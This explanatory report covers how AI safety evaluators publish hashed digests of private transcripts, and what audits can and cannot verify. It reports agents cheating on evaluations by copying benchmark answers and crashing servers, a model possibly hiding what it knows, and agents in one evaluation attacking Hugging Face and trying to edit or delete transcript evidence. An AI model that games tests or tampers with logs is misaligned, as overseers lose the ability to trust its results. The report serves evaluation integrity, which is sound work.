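# Hashed private transcripts and public summaries in AI safety evaluation reporting

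## Private transcripts, public summaries and the hash that links them

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, in areas where misuse or error could cause serious harm. For example, it might test whether the model can break into a computer system or whether it refuses to help with a weapon. The evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks, scores the runs and reports a number. Evaluators often cannot publish the transcripts, which are the full logs of the runs. Some instead publish a public summary, a file containing the evaluation's results and settings and a cryptographic hash of each withheld transcript. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check whether even one character has changed.

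This arrangement involves four parties. The developer built and owns the model. The evaluator tests it, and may be a government institute, an outside organisation or a team inside the developer. The auditor is later shown some or all of the transcripts by the evaluator, in confidence. The reader sees only what the evaluator published. A hash is useful to the auditor, who can check the transcripts against it, but on its own it is of little use to the reader, who has no transcripts to check.

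### What a transcript contains and why evaluators read it

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on a task. An agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools. The log opens with the task instruction, then alternates between the model's output (commentary, reasoning and tool calls) and what the tools returned. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues also include the metadata that evaluation software records, such as timestamps, token counts and error codes, and sometimes the score. Many of AISI's transcripts run past 10,000 words for a single attempt at a task.

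AISI's study shows why evaluators read transcripts. Its researchers gave nine models 71 cybersecurity puzzles, each requiring the agent to find a hidden string, called a flag, by reverse-engineering or attacking a system. Each model attempted each puzzle ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The headline figures were pass rates, with the newest models from the two developers solving 55% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts. The researchers then read a sample of failed attempts by hand, measured the length and make-up of the transcripts, and searched a subset for particular phrases, partly with the help of a second language model.

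Transcripts can reveal problems that a pass rate does not show. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, formed an unusual cluster, each about 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which B4 typically entered into the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B4's score correctly counted the flags it found, but AISI concluded that the score could not support a claim about B4's ability because the model had never engaged with the task in nearly a third of its attempts. Another model, B5, had a usage-policy flag in 31% of its transcripts.

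Refusals make a model look weaker than it is, but cheating makes it look stronger. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that came across the benchmark in a public repository and copied the answers. At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past transcripts for successes achieved by cheating. They found that agents had cheated to reach a solution in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity puzzles. On an internal CAISI benchmark, the figure was 4.8%. Those agents had crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a specific vulnerability.

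AISI has since made manual review of transcripts a standing part of its published capability evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model it checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, but to the best of the institute's knowledge, no cheating went undetected in the results it reports. Readers cannot verify this without the transcripts. Even the evaluator's log may be incomplete, as AISI's were for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to those models' reasoning. Hashing an incomplete log makes later changes detectable but does not reveal the gaps.

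### Why the transcripts stay private

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, group the reasons for secrecy by which party has them. If an evaluator's questions leak into the training data of a later model, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Tests in fields such as cybersecurity can also contain harmful information, and a transcript of a successful run includes the working answer as well as the question. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the scoring method can need protection too, and cite Volkswagen as a cautionary example. The company's cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. A developer that knows exactly how an evaluator scores a model could likewise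 improve the score without improving the property it is meant to measure.

AISI also withheld information in its own transcript study. It anonymised the models and their developers, and the example tasks it printed were synthetic, written to resemble the real ones. It outlined its 144-word system prompt instead of printing it, because it saw a small risk that disclosure would affect the validity of later evaluations.

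The developer's reasons are mostly commercial, with some legal and security concerns. Bucknall and colleagues list what a developer may want to keep private: the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), its architecture, its training methods and data, the exact version under test, the way it samples its answers, and the details of its safeguards. A transcript doesn't contain the weights, but it can reveal some of the rest. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do often need a version without safeguards, and a developer is unlikely to want that version's outputs circulated. A log of a safeguard test would show which attacks succeeded.

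An evaluator can set aside its own reason for keeping transcripts private, for instance by retiring a set of questions and releasing the transcripts that contain them, but it cannot set aside the developer's.

Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be what the model owner wants to keep from the evaluator and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same sets with the roles reversed. A privacy problem exists if either overlap, $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$, is non-empty, and it is mutual if both are. The second overlap is less obvious because the owner has no direct need to see the test questions. It arises because the owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator sends.

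Current practice largely favours the developer in this conflict. Evaluators usually reach a proprietary model through an API that the developer operates, so the developer's machines receive their prompts in plain text. Some developers offer to retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark keep a separate "semi-private" question set for testing commercial models. Running the model on the evaluator's own machines would solve the problem, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports no known case of an external evaluator receiving a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. A "private" transcript is therefore hidden from the public, but the developer may well have seen most of it, regardless of the contract's terms on data retention.

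Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that the public should see evaluations in order to judge their quality, and they find it compelling. They reply that there are degrees of openness. An accreditation body could approve competent evaluators, or evaluators could keep only the national-security material private and open up the rest. With accreditation, readers still rely on the accreditor's judgment of the evaluator, and partial openness doesn't let them check the part that stays private. Publishing hashes is a more modest measure than either, and much cheaper. It lets an auditor detect whether the evaluator has later altered the transcripts, but it doesn't show readers the transcripts or assure them of their quality.

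### How the procedure works

The output of a hash function is called a digest. According to the *message digest* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, changing a single bit of the input yields a completely different digest. The link between transcript and summary depends on this property. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 256-bit digest, whether the file is one byte or many gigabytes. Written in hexadecimal, the digest is 64 characters long.

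A digest doesn't show who wrote a file, when it was written or whether other files are missing, so evaluators also need signatures, trusted timestamps and manifests. A signature is a value that someone computes from a file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder approved that exact file. A trusted timestamp is evidence from someone other than the author that a digest existed by a certain time. A manifest is a list, fixed before the runs begin, of every run that should produce a record.

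In a hypothetical example of the basic procedure, an evaluator sends a model 1,024 harmful requests, one per run. It publishes a single result, that the model refused 896 of them (87.5%), and keeps the transcripts private. It signs nothing and publishes no manifest.

1. After each run the evaluator saves the transcript, together with its label ("refused" or "complied"), as one file, and leaves that file alone from then on.
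2. It computes the SHA-256 digest of every file. The 1,024 digests take up 32 kilobytes in all, against transcripts that may run to millions of words.
3. It publishes the summary, with the refusal rate, the settings of the test and the list of digests.
4. Some months later an auditor asks to see the evidence, and the evaluator hands over some or all of the files through a secure channel.
5. The auditor computes the digest of each file afresh and compares it with the published one. A match means that the file is the one the evaluator hashed. A mismatch means that something in it has changed, though the digest gives no clue as to what or why.

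The second step is more complicated in real schemes because an outsider can guess the contents of a short or predictable file and check the guess against the file's digest, and because an evaluator may prefer to combine all 1,024 digests into one.

*ClaimReceipt* (2026), a proposed format for evaluations of AI agents, follows the same outline. Its public receipt contains hashes of the manifest and the evaluation's files, the exact values claimed, and counts of the runs the records cover. The hidden material goes into an encrypted store that an auditor can open, described in the proposal as "not a public transcript". In the worked example, a simulated marketplace, this material includes the highest price a buyer would pay. The auditor needs that figure to check the scores, but the marketplace's purpose may be to keep it from the seller.

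The comparison in the last step is much more useful if someone besides the evaluator has a copy of the file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out a checklist for verifying an AI system's assessment of a grant application. The verifier checks a signature, confirms that the approved model and prompt were used, checks that the output matches its hash, and confirms that a trusted authority supplied the timestamp. The verifier also compares the hash of the application with the original file, which the funding agency holds in its submission system. The invented evaluator's transcripts have no such independent original, because the evaluator wrote the files, hashed them and published the hashes itself.

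### What a reader can check, and what an auditor can

On publication day, a reader of the invented evaluator's summary can confirm that 896 out of 1,024 is 87.5%, that the list has 1,024 entries and that no two are the same (a repeated digest would mean two identical files). The reader learns almost nothing about the transcripts, because the list would look no different if the evaluator had hashed 1,024 files of random characters. Saving a copy of the list is the most useful thing a reader can do, because the evaluator controls the page it appears on and could later replace the list and the files together.

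An auditor with all 1,024 files can recompute every digest, read the exchanges, look for bugs of the kind AISI found, and recount the refusals. Reading everything is expensive, though software helps. AISI paid about £30 to have a language model check 90 long transcripts for a single feature. The auditor may therefore prefer to read a sample. Suppose the evaluator labelled 50 compliant answers as refusals. If the auditor picks 60 of the 1,024 files at random, the chance of including at least one of the 50 is about 95%. The evaluator can't secretly correct the chosen files after learning which they are, because they would no longer match the published digests. If the evaluator picks the 60 files itself, it can leave out the mislabelled ones.

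The recount may still differ from the public summary even if every digest matches, because "refusal" has no single meaning. Dubois and colleagues found this when they tried to detect refusals in logs of cybersecurity tests. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals in other wording, so they built a classifier with four categories: the agent earnestly tries the task; shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress; avoids the task without openly refusing; or refuses persistently and never attempts it.

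Suppose the auditor sorts the invented evaluator's 896 refusals this way and finds 700 persistent refusals, 90 evasions and 106 runs in which the model objected at first and then gave substantial help. Counting only the persistent refusals gives a rate of 68.4%. Adding the evasions gives 77.1%, and adding the other 106 runs gives the published 87.5%. For a safety claim, those 106 runs look more like failures than refusals, because the person asking got the help. The auditor can discover the problem only by reading the transcripts, and can call it an error only if the evaluator stated its counting rule in the summary.

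## What a published hash proves, and what it can leak

When a transcript matches its published digest, an auditor can conclude that the evaluator has not changed the file since publishing the digest, but only if the hash function is strong. With a weak function, the evaluator may be able to substitute a different file with the same digest. Even a strong function, used carelessly, may let an outsider work out what a withheld file contains.

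### Collisions and preimages

There are more possible files than the $2^{256}$ possible SHA-256 digests, so some different files must share a digest. Such a pair is called a collision. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can find a collision in practice, even when free to choose both files. The obvious method is to hash file after file until two digests match. For an $n$-bit digest this takes about $2^{n/2}$ attempts, by the same arithmetic that makes a shared birthday likely in a group of 23 people. For SHA-256 that is $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

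Preimage resistance means that, given only a digest, nobody can in practice find a file that produces it. Trying files at random against a SHA-256 digest would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

Collision resistance protects the auditor from the evaluator, who writes the files and could otherwise prepare two versions of one file with the same hash before publishing it. Preimage resistance makes it hard for an outsider to recover the withheld transcript from its hash, but this protection is weaker than it sounds.

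### Binding and hiding

What the evaluator needs is a commitment, a published value that fixes a hidden message without revealing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) introduces the idea with an insurance company whose pricing model has passed an audit. The company wants to keep the model secret, but its customers want to know that it hasn't since switched to another one. It therefore publishes

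$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(m; r),$$

where $m$ is the secret message (here the model), $r$ is a random value and $c$ is the commitment. To open the commitment, the company shows a verifier $m$ and $r$, and the verifier recomputes $c$.

A commitment scheme is binding if nobody can feasibly open the same commitment $c$ to two different messages, and hiding if $c$ reveals nothing about the message $m$. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) suggest that an AI provider could use such a scheme to commit publicly to facts about its model, such as its training data, and later open the commitments for a regulator.

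Cryptographers define hiding with a game. An attacker names two messages, and someone else secretly picks one and gives the attacker a commitment to it. The scheme is hiding if the attacker can't guess which message was picked noticeably better than chance.

A bare hash, $c = H(m)$, is binding if the hash function $H$ is collision resistant, but it doesn't hide which of two known messages was hashed. An attacker can compute $H(m_0)$ and $H(m_1)$ and see which one equals $c$. This works for messages of any length, because a bare hash adds no randomness, so the same message always gives the same digest.

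Preimage resistance doesn't stop an attacker from guessing a message and hashing it to check the guess. It only makes the message hard to find for an attacker who knows nothing about it except its hash. It also doesn't guarantee that every part of the message stays hidden. A function that output the first bit of a file, followed by the file's SHA-256 digest, would still be very hard to invert.

### Guessing the contents of a hashed file

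An outsider can attack a bare hash by listing everything the file might contain, hashing each candidate and looking for a match. If an evaluator hashes each run's verdict separately, and the only possible verdicts are "refused", "complied" and "unclear", the outsider can learn the verdict of every run by computing three hashes and comparing them with the published ones.

Larger fields take longer to guess, but guessing them is often still quick. A field with 40 unknown bits has $2^{40}$ equally likely values, about 1.1 trillion. At a billion hashes a second, an attacker can test them all in about 18 minutes.

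Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) worked through this attack for text written by language models in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They propose a device that would hash all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that an inspector could later demand the data behind any hash. The operator might fear that the inspector would guess the data from the hashes instead of asking for it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable wrapper, a table of 200,000 hashes would let the inspector recover everything the model wrote.

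Cankaya and colleagues then ask how much text a hash must cover to be safe. They assume a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, as fast as those built for Bitcoin mining, although they expect a real attack on longer inputs to run ten to a hundred times slower. In a month, such a chip computes $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ hashes, enough to try every sequence of about 3.9 tokens. A thousand chips raise that only to 4.5. But real text is far more predictable than random tokens. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, one chip can search sequences of nearly seven tokens in the same time. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens under each hash, or hashing many network packets together.

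Ten tokens are enough to prevent guessing only if the text is hard to predict. In AISI's puzzles, model B4 repeated "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which is about ten tokens long and would be one of an attacker's first guesses.

| Unknown bits | Time at a billion hashes a second | Time at 200 trillion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 minutes | under a hundredth of a second |
| 64 | 585 years | 26 hours |
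| 128 | $10^{22}$ years | $5 \times 10^{16}$ years |

Even a long transcript may be guessable, because most of its text may be predictable. Suppose an evaluator takes its harmful requests from a public list, turns off random sampling so that the model gives the same reply each time, and publishes those settings in its summary. Anyone with access to the model can send it each request on the list, build a file in the evaluator's format with each possible label, and compare the file's hash with the published one. A match confirms the request, the reply and the label. If the model complied, the attacker has learned that the request works. A developer can use the same method to check whether a question it suspects is in a private test set is actually there, and then train on it.

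One obstacle for the attacker is the file's metadata, which must be guessed along with the text. If the file contains a single timestamp accurate to the millisecond and the attacker knows the day, there are 86.4 million possibilities, and trying them all adds less than a tenth of a second per candidate at a billion hashes a second. A long agent transcript with hundreds of timestamps and unpredictable tool results is much harder to guess, as is a file containing a long random run identifier that the evaluator keeps private.

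The other obstacle is that computers don't always reproduce a model's arithmetic exactly. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) studied how a client could check a model that an outside company had trained for it. When they ran the same matrix multiplications on a graphics chip and an ordinary processor, between 0.042% and 0.195% of the resulting numbers differed. But with deterministic settings, they repeated 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and got bit-for-bit identical results. An evaluator therefore can't rely on numerical differences to prevent an attack, although they may do so in some cases.

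Other recent designs have had to address the same weakness. *AEX* (2026), a proposed format for signed records of requests to language models, warns that observers could identify short, predictable requests from their commitments by testing guesses from a dictionary. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving facts about a model's training, the auditor is the one likely to guess. A row of model weights stored at low precision can have so few possible values that an auditor can guess the row, recompute its commitment and confirm the guess.

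### Adding a nonce

The random value $r$ in the definition of a commitment protects against such guessing. Cryptographers call it a nonce or, when they append it to the message, often a salt. Before hashing a transcript, the evaluator generates a long nonce, combines it with the transcript and keeps the nonce secret. An attacker who guesses the transcript perfectly must still guess the nonce, and the last row of the table shows how long that takes for a 128-bit nonce.

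Xia and colleagues simply append a 256-bit random value to each record before hashing. A more formal method is HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key, with the nonce as the key. In the form that *ClaimReceipt* specifies, the commitment is

$$c = \mathrm{HMAC}_r(\text{tag} \,\|\, \text{length of } m \,\|\, m),$$

where $\|$ means "followed by" and $r$ is a fresh nonce of 32 bytes. The tag names the kind of data, so that nobody can pass off a commitment to a verdict as a commitment to a transcript. The length marks where the tag stops and the message starts. Without it, the tag "run" with the message "12" and the tag "run1" with the message "2" would produce the same bytes.

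HMAC hashes twice:

$$\mathrm{HMAC}_r(x) = H\big((r \oplus a) \,\|\, H((r \oplus b) \,\|\, x)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fixed public constants, $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR, and zeros pad the nonce to the length of the constants. The result is binding if collisions in $H$ are hard to find. Suppose the evaluator finds two different openings, $(r, x)$ and $(r', x')$, that give the same $c$. If the outer hash received two different inputs, they form a collision in $H$. If it received the same input, then $r = r'$ and the two inner digests are equal. Because the openings differ, $x \neq x'$, so the inner hash has a collision. Hiding rests on a separate assumption, that HMAC's output looks random to anyone without the key.

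Every transcript needs its own nonce. If the evaluator reused one nonce, opening a single transcript would let the auditor test guesses about all the others. The nonces for 1,024 transcripts take up 32 kilobytes, and the evaluator has to protect them as carefully as the transcripts. No one can open a commitment without its nonce, and an auditor can't tell whether the evaluator has lost a nonce or is withholding it.

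Using a fresh nonce for each entry also prevents readers from spotting a transcript that the evaluator has listed twice, because the two digests differ. Only an auditor who opens both entries will notice the duplicate.

### Hashed benchmark answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), an early proposal to use hashes in AI safety evaluation, could not use a secret nonce. It aimed to test dangerous knowledge publicly, for example about biological weapons, without publishing the answers. It borrowed its method from websites, which store a hash of each user's password and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types.

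Experts write questions with short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, and hash each answer together with its question. A coordinator sends every expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to the ones they can answer. The coordinator, who never sees an answer, then drops any question with too few answers or with hashes that don't match, and publishes the remaining questions in plain text beside the hashed answers. To test a model, a developer hashes its answers and looks for matches among the published hashes.

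Anyone must be able to check a correct answer, so anyone can also check a guess. Mixing the question into the hash prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashes and using it against every question, but the question is public and adds no secrecy. The remaining defense is to make each guess slow to check. Bricman suggests argon2id, a hash function designed to be slow and use a lot of memory, with settings at which one processor core manages about one hash a minute. At that rate, a list of 10,000 chemical names takes about a week on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand. An attacker can try both answers to a yes-or-no question in two minutes on one core, so Bricman asks for obscure answers.

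Bricman also lists attacks that password systems don't face. A language model that fails a question at first can rank the likely answers, which greatly shortens the search. Slow hashing is the main defence against this too, though Bricman argues that a model that finds the answer this way already had part of the knowledge. A model might also hide what it knows. Someone might train a model to find the answers, though all-or-nothing marking and slow checks would make that difficult. A developer might falsely report a higher or lower score, and the hashes can't prevent this.

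The published questions might also draw attention to the dangerous topics. Bricman considers mixing in harmless ones, but that would make the score less informative. If a tenth of the questions were sensitive, a model could score 90% and still miss every sensitive one.

An evaluator with a confidential auditor is better placed, because it can give the nonce to that auditor and to nobody else.

### Twelve predictions with one digest

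A nonce does not make a commitment binding if the hash function is broken. In November 2007, the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the following year's election. They published the digest of a PDF file containing the prediction, computed with the then widely used hash function MD5, and promised to release the file after the vote.

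They explained the trick on the same page. They had prepared twelve PDFs with the same MD5 digest, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. After the election they could have released the one naming the actual winner and discarded the others.

In 2004, other researchers found the first MD5 collisions, which were pairs of random-looking strings. Stevens and colleagues used a stronger technique, the chosen-prefix collision. They started with two files whose openings could differ in any way, then calculated a block of data to add to each so that MD5 reached the same internal state in both. They could then add any identical ending to both files and the digests would stay equal. They hid the added blocks in an image object that doesn't appear on the page. Giving twelve files the same digest took eleven such collisions, each needing less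 than two days on one PlayStation and one ordinary computer.

Nobody examining one file, even bit by bit, could have told that eleven others had the same digest. A digital signature on one file was valid for all twelve because it covered only the digest.

An evaluator using MD5 could do the same with a transcript, preparing one version in which the model refuses and another in which it complies. A screenshot stored in the log would be a convenient place for the extra data. Whoever creates the files has to prepare both versions before publishing the digest, so an evaluator who honestly published the MD5 digest of one transcript couldn't later produce a substitute with the same digest. But an auditor can't tell whether the evaluator prepared a second version, so MD5 offers no protection when the evaluator's own honesty is in doubt. No collision is publicly known for full SHA-256.

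### Why a single space breaks the match

A strong hash function creates a practical difficulty of its own, because it treats every difference between two files alike. Evaluation software commonly stores logs as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. These two lines contain the same information:

`{"run": 17, "verdict": "refused"}`

`{"verdict":"refused","run":17}`

The order differs, and the first line has spaces that the second lacks. Either difference produces an unrelated digest. If the evaluator hashes the first version, loads it into a database and later exports the second, the auditor will see a mismatch but cannot tell reformatting from tampering.

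One solution is to hash the file exactly as the software wrote it and keep it unchanged. Another is to agree on a canonical form, a single permitted way to write any given content. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the named properties, writes each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the text as UTF-8. It keeps the order of lists, so swapping two messages in a conversation still changes the digest, as it should. The document is informational and not an internet standard.

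Its number format could cause problems for an evaluator because it is exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 quadrillion. Some software writes timestamps as nanoseconds since 1970. These are now about 200 times larger than that limit, and the format would round them to the nearest 256 nanoseconds. Two different logs could then have the same canonical form, and so the same digest, without any collision in the hash function. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

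They also leave accented characters unchanged. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a code, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen but produce different digests, which matters to an evaluator who tests a model in French or Vietnamese.

### One root for 1,024 transcripts

The evaluator could publish all 1,024 commitments as a list or combine them into one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes vector commitments, a general tool for doing this. A vector commitment fixes a sequence of values and lets its creator reveal the value at one position without revealing the others. It is usually built as a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

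The evaluator puts the 1,024 commitments in order and hashes them in neighbouring pairs, which gives 512 digests. It hashes those in pairs to get 256, and repeats this until, after ten rounds in total, one digest remains, called the root. The evaluator has to publish only the root. Changing any transcript changes its commitment and every digest above it, up to the root.

To prove that transcript number 300 belongs to the tree, the evaluator gives the auditor the transcript, its nonce, its position and ten sibling digests. The auditor recomputes the transcript's commitment, hashes it with the first sibling, then hashes each result with the next sibling. After ten steps, the result should equal the published root. At 32 bytes each, the ten siblings total 320 bytes. The proof grows slowly with the number of runs. Proving that one of the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's puzzle study belongs to a tree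 of them all would take 13 siblings, or 416 bytes.

The first sibling is the commitment to the neighbouring transcript, which the auditor may not be allowed to see. The nonces also prevent the auditor from testing guesses about that transcript, which would be possible if the evaluator had built the tree from bare hashes.

For a test of this size, the tree saves little space because the full list is only 32 kilobytes. But its root fits on one line of a report, where readers can copy it and a newspaper could print it. The root doesn't show how many transcripts it covers, so the evaluator should publish that number too. Xia and colleagues include the count in the record they seal before an audit.

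### How many transcripts to open

An auditor who opens only a random sample can work out how likely it is to catch mislabelled transcripts. If a fraction $p$ of the transcripts contradict their labels and the auditor opens $k$ at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Cankaya and colleagues use this formula for their inspector, who would need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching misreporting that affects one record in a thousand. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an auditor needs far fewer checks to find an error. With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 59$, the chance is $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or about 95%.

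The formula assumes a very large collection, or an auditor who might draw the same transcript twice. For $N$ transcripts of which $b$ are wrong, and a sample without repeats, Xia and colleagues give the exact version:

$$1 - \binom{N-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

If 51 of the 1,024 labels were wrong, opening 59 transcripts would give a 95.5% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If all 51 were compliant answers marked as refusals, the true refusal rate would be 82.5%, not the published 87.5%. So even if all 59 opened transcripts are labeled correctly, the published rate could still be off by several percentage points.

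Small numbers of errors are much harder to find. If ten of the 1,024 labels are wrong, a sample of 59 transcripts has only a 45% chance of including one, and the auditor would have to open 264 to reach 95%. A sample of 59 would miss a single wrong label 94% of the time. One false label is enough to overturn a claim that the model never complied, so checking that claim requires reading all 1,024 transcripts.

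Auditors can focus on transcripts that look suspicious, such as unusually short ones, but this may miss some kinds of tampering. Xia and colleagues tried something similar with training records, concentrating their checks on steps where the reported figures looked odd. These included 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped an update. In two tests with altered learning rates, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67%. With skipped updates, it took 38% longer than random sampling. The party under audit supplied the figures that guided the search and could have changed them to look normal. An evaluator that supplies the lengths and scores of its own transcripts could do the same.

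These probabilities hold only if the auditor draws the sample after the evaluator has published the root. If the evaluator knows the sample beforehand, it can correct those 59 files and leave the rest. A rule that computes the sample from the root alone has the same weakness, because the evaluator can keep changing a nonce to get new roots until the rule selects only correctly labelled files. With 51 wrong labels, about one root in 22 would produce such a sample, and a computer can try 22 roots in a fraction of a second.

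Xia and colleagues' protocol prevents this by combining the sealed record with a number that a public randomness service issues only after the sealing, although their prototype draws its random numbers locally. The coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use elsewhere in their design would also work here. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the combination determines the sample. Either method also lets the auditor show readers that it didn't choose a convenient sample.

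The auditor should also count a missing transcript or nonce as a contradicted label. If the auditor just drew another run instead, the evaluator could withhold any unfavorable file by claiming to have lost it. Even with this rule, the auditor can sample only the runs that the evaluator put into the tree.

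## What a self-authored, unsigned record leaves unproved

An auditor who finds that the digests match learns only that the hypothetical evaluator's 1,024 files haven't changed. The auditor still doesn't know whether the runs took place, how many other runs there were, when the evaluator made the files, or whether the summary came from the evaluator.

Signatures, outside timestamps and manifests each close some of these gaps. A transparency log can also close some. It is a public append-only list whose operator can't remove or alter entries undetected as long as others monitor it. An independent witness, who has no stake in the result and watches the runs or keeps a separate copy of the records, can close most of the gaps. The table shows how each remedy, used alone, affects each threat.

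| Threat | Digest | Signature | Outside timestamp | Transparency log | Prior manifest | Independent witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator invents transcripts | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it watches the runs |
| Evaluator publishes only its best run | No | No | No | Only if every run goes into the log | Yes, for runs on the list | Yes, if it sees every run |
| Evaluator backdates the record | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
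| Evaluator replaces transcript and digest together | No | No | Shows that the new pair is later | Yes | No | Yes, if it kept the old digest |
| Someone else edits the summary | No | Yes | Shows that the edited copy is later | Yes | No | Yes, if it kept a copy |
| Evaluator denies authorship | No | Yes | No | Only if entries carry signatures | No | Yes, if it got the record from the evaluator |
| Evaluator loses a transcript or refuses to open it | Shows the gap | No | No | Shows the gap | Shows the gap | Only if it kept a copy |

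### Invented transcripts

An evaluator could have a language model write all 1,024 transcripts in an afternoon, without ever contacting the model it claims to have tested, and every digest would still match. A signature and a timestamp would establish only that this evaluator had vouched for the fabricated transcripts by a certain date. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, which proposes a way to record the actions of AI agents, Brömme (2026) distinguishes whether a record has stayed intact from whether it was authentic when captured. He warns that a compromised logging system could suppress the real exchange and commit to a harmless substitute.

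An honest evaluator can still commit to a false record if an agent alters the log before it is hashed. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Brömme, investigators from METR and Redwood Research documented attempts by the agents to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence, with limited success in faking tool calls. Hashing each message as it arrives, on a machine the agent can't reach, leaves less time for tampering. The newsletter writer arksher makes the same point about timing in *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn’t Edited?*, arguing that if the system creates no entry when the action happens, no forensic technique can recover one later.

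An auditor can check whether transcripts were invented by sending some of the same requests to the same model. If the evaluator used deterministic settings, close agreement would be hard to fake. With random sampling, the auditor can compare only the overall rates. Neither check works once the developer has retired the model. The auditor may also be able to compare an outside evaluator's transcripts with the developer's own records of the requests. This comparison is weaker when a developer tests its own model, because the same company holds both sets of records.

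### The best of 20 runs

An evaluator can also mislead readers with transcripts that are entirely genuine. Take a model that truly refuses 80% of harmful requests, and a test of 100 prompts. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. If the evaluator runs the whole test 20 times with random sampling on, the results scatter around 80%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which here gives 87.5%. The exact binomial calculation gives 87.2%.

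The evaluator publishes the best of 20 runs with its digests and deletes the other 19. An auditor who opens all 100 transcripts from the published run finds that every digest matches and that the refusal count gives the published 87%. A reader who assumes there was only one run would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 80.4% to 93.6%, which narrowly excludes the true rate.

Each extra run adds less to the expected best score. The best of five averages about 85%, and the best of 50 about 88.5%. A larger test limits the gain much more. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error is 1.25 points and the best of 20 runs averages 82.3%. Reaching the invented evaluator's 87.5% by luck would take more than a billion runs on average. But the evaluator can also choose among system prompts, model versions, sets of requests or rules for counting a refusal. These choices change the underlying rate,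 so a larger test does not limit their effect.

Evaluators can report a skewed selection of runs without acting in bad faith. Software crashes and wrong settings give them good reasons to discard some runs. But an evaluator that looks hard for bugs only after a disappointing result will discard too many of the disappointing runs and keep too many of the favorable ones.

A manifest published beforehand, such as the one *ClaimReceipt* hashes into its receipts, would let the auditor ask for the 19 missing runs. Together, the 20 runs would give a rate close to 80%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. But the evaluator also writes the manifest, so the evaluator can do 20 runs in private, pick the best one, publish a manifest that lists one forthcoming run, and present the chosen run's transcripts a week later.

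### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

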